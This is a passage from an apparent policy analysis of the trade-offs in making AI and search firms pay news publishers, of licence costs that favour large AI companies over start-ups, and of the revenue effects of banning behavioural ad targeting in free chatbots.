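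Compulsory payment can also backfire. Google closed Google News in Spain in 2014 after a new law required it to pay publishers. *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption* (Susan Athey, Markus Mobius and Jeno Pal, 2017) found that Google News users then read about 20% less news and viewed about 10% fewer pages on publishers' own sites. Small publishers suffered most of the loss. When Canada passed a payment law in 2023, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram, but Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. The Spanish result may not carry over to AI summaries, because Google News sent readers to publishers, while summaries keep many of them away.

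High content prices would also protect the largest AI companies. A $60 million annual licence would cost OpenAI about 0.1% of its $50 billion annualised revenue, but it would cost a start-up with $100 million in revenue 60%. With fewer competitors, users would have fewer alternatives when quality fell. Rules that apply only to Google have a different drawback, since its AI rivals can keep using the same pages without the same duties. Yet KGI (2026), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, criticised the CMA's wider proposals because they would do little to help rival search engines.

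Limits on advertising could reduce what people get for free. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) found that ads sold for 52% less when users had opted out of targeting based on their behaviour. If a ban on using personal profiles to target ads had the same effect on ChatGPT, the average income from a free user would fall from about eight cents a month to four. The lost four cents would have paid for about 12 short questions. The loss would probably be smaller, because OpenAI could still match an ad for tents to a question about tents.
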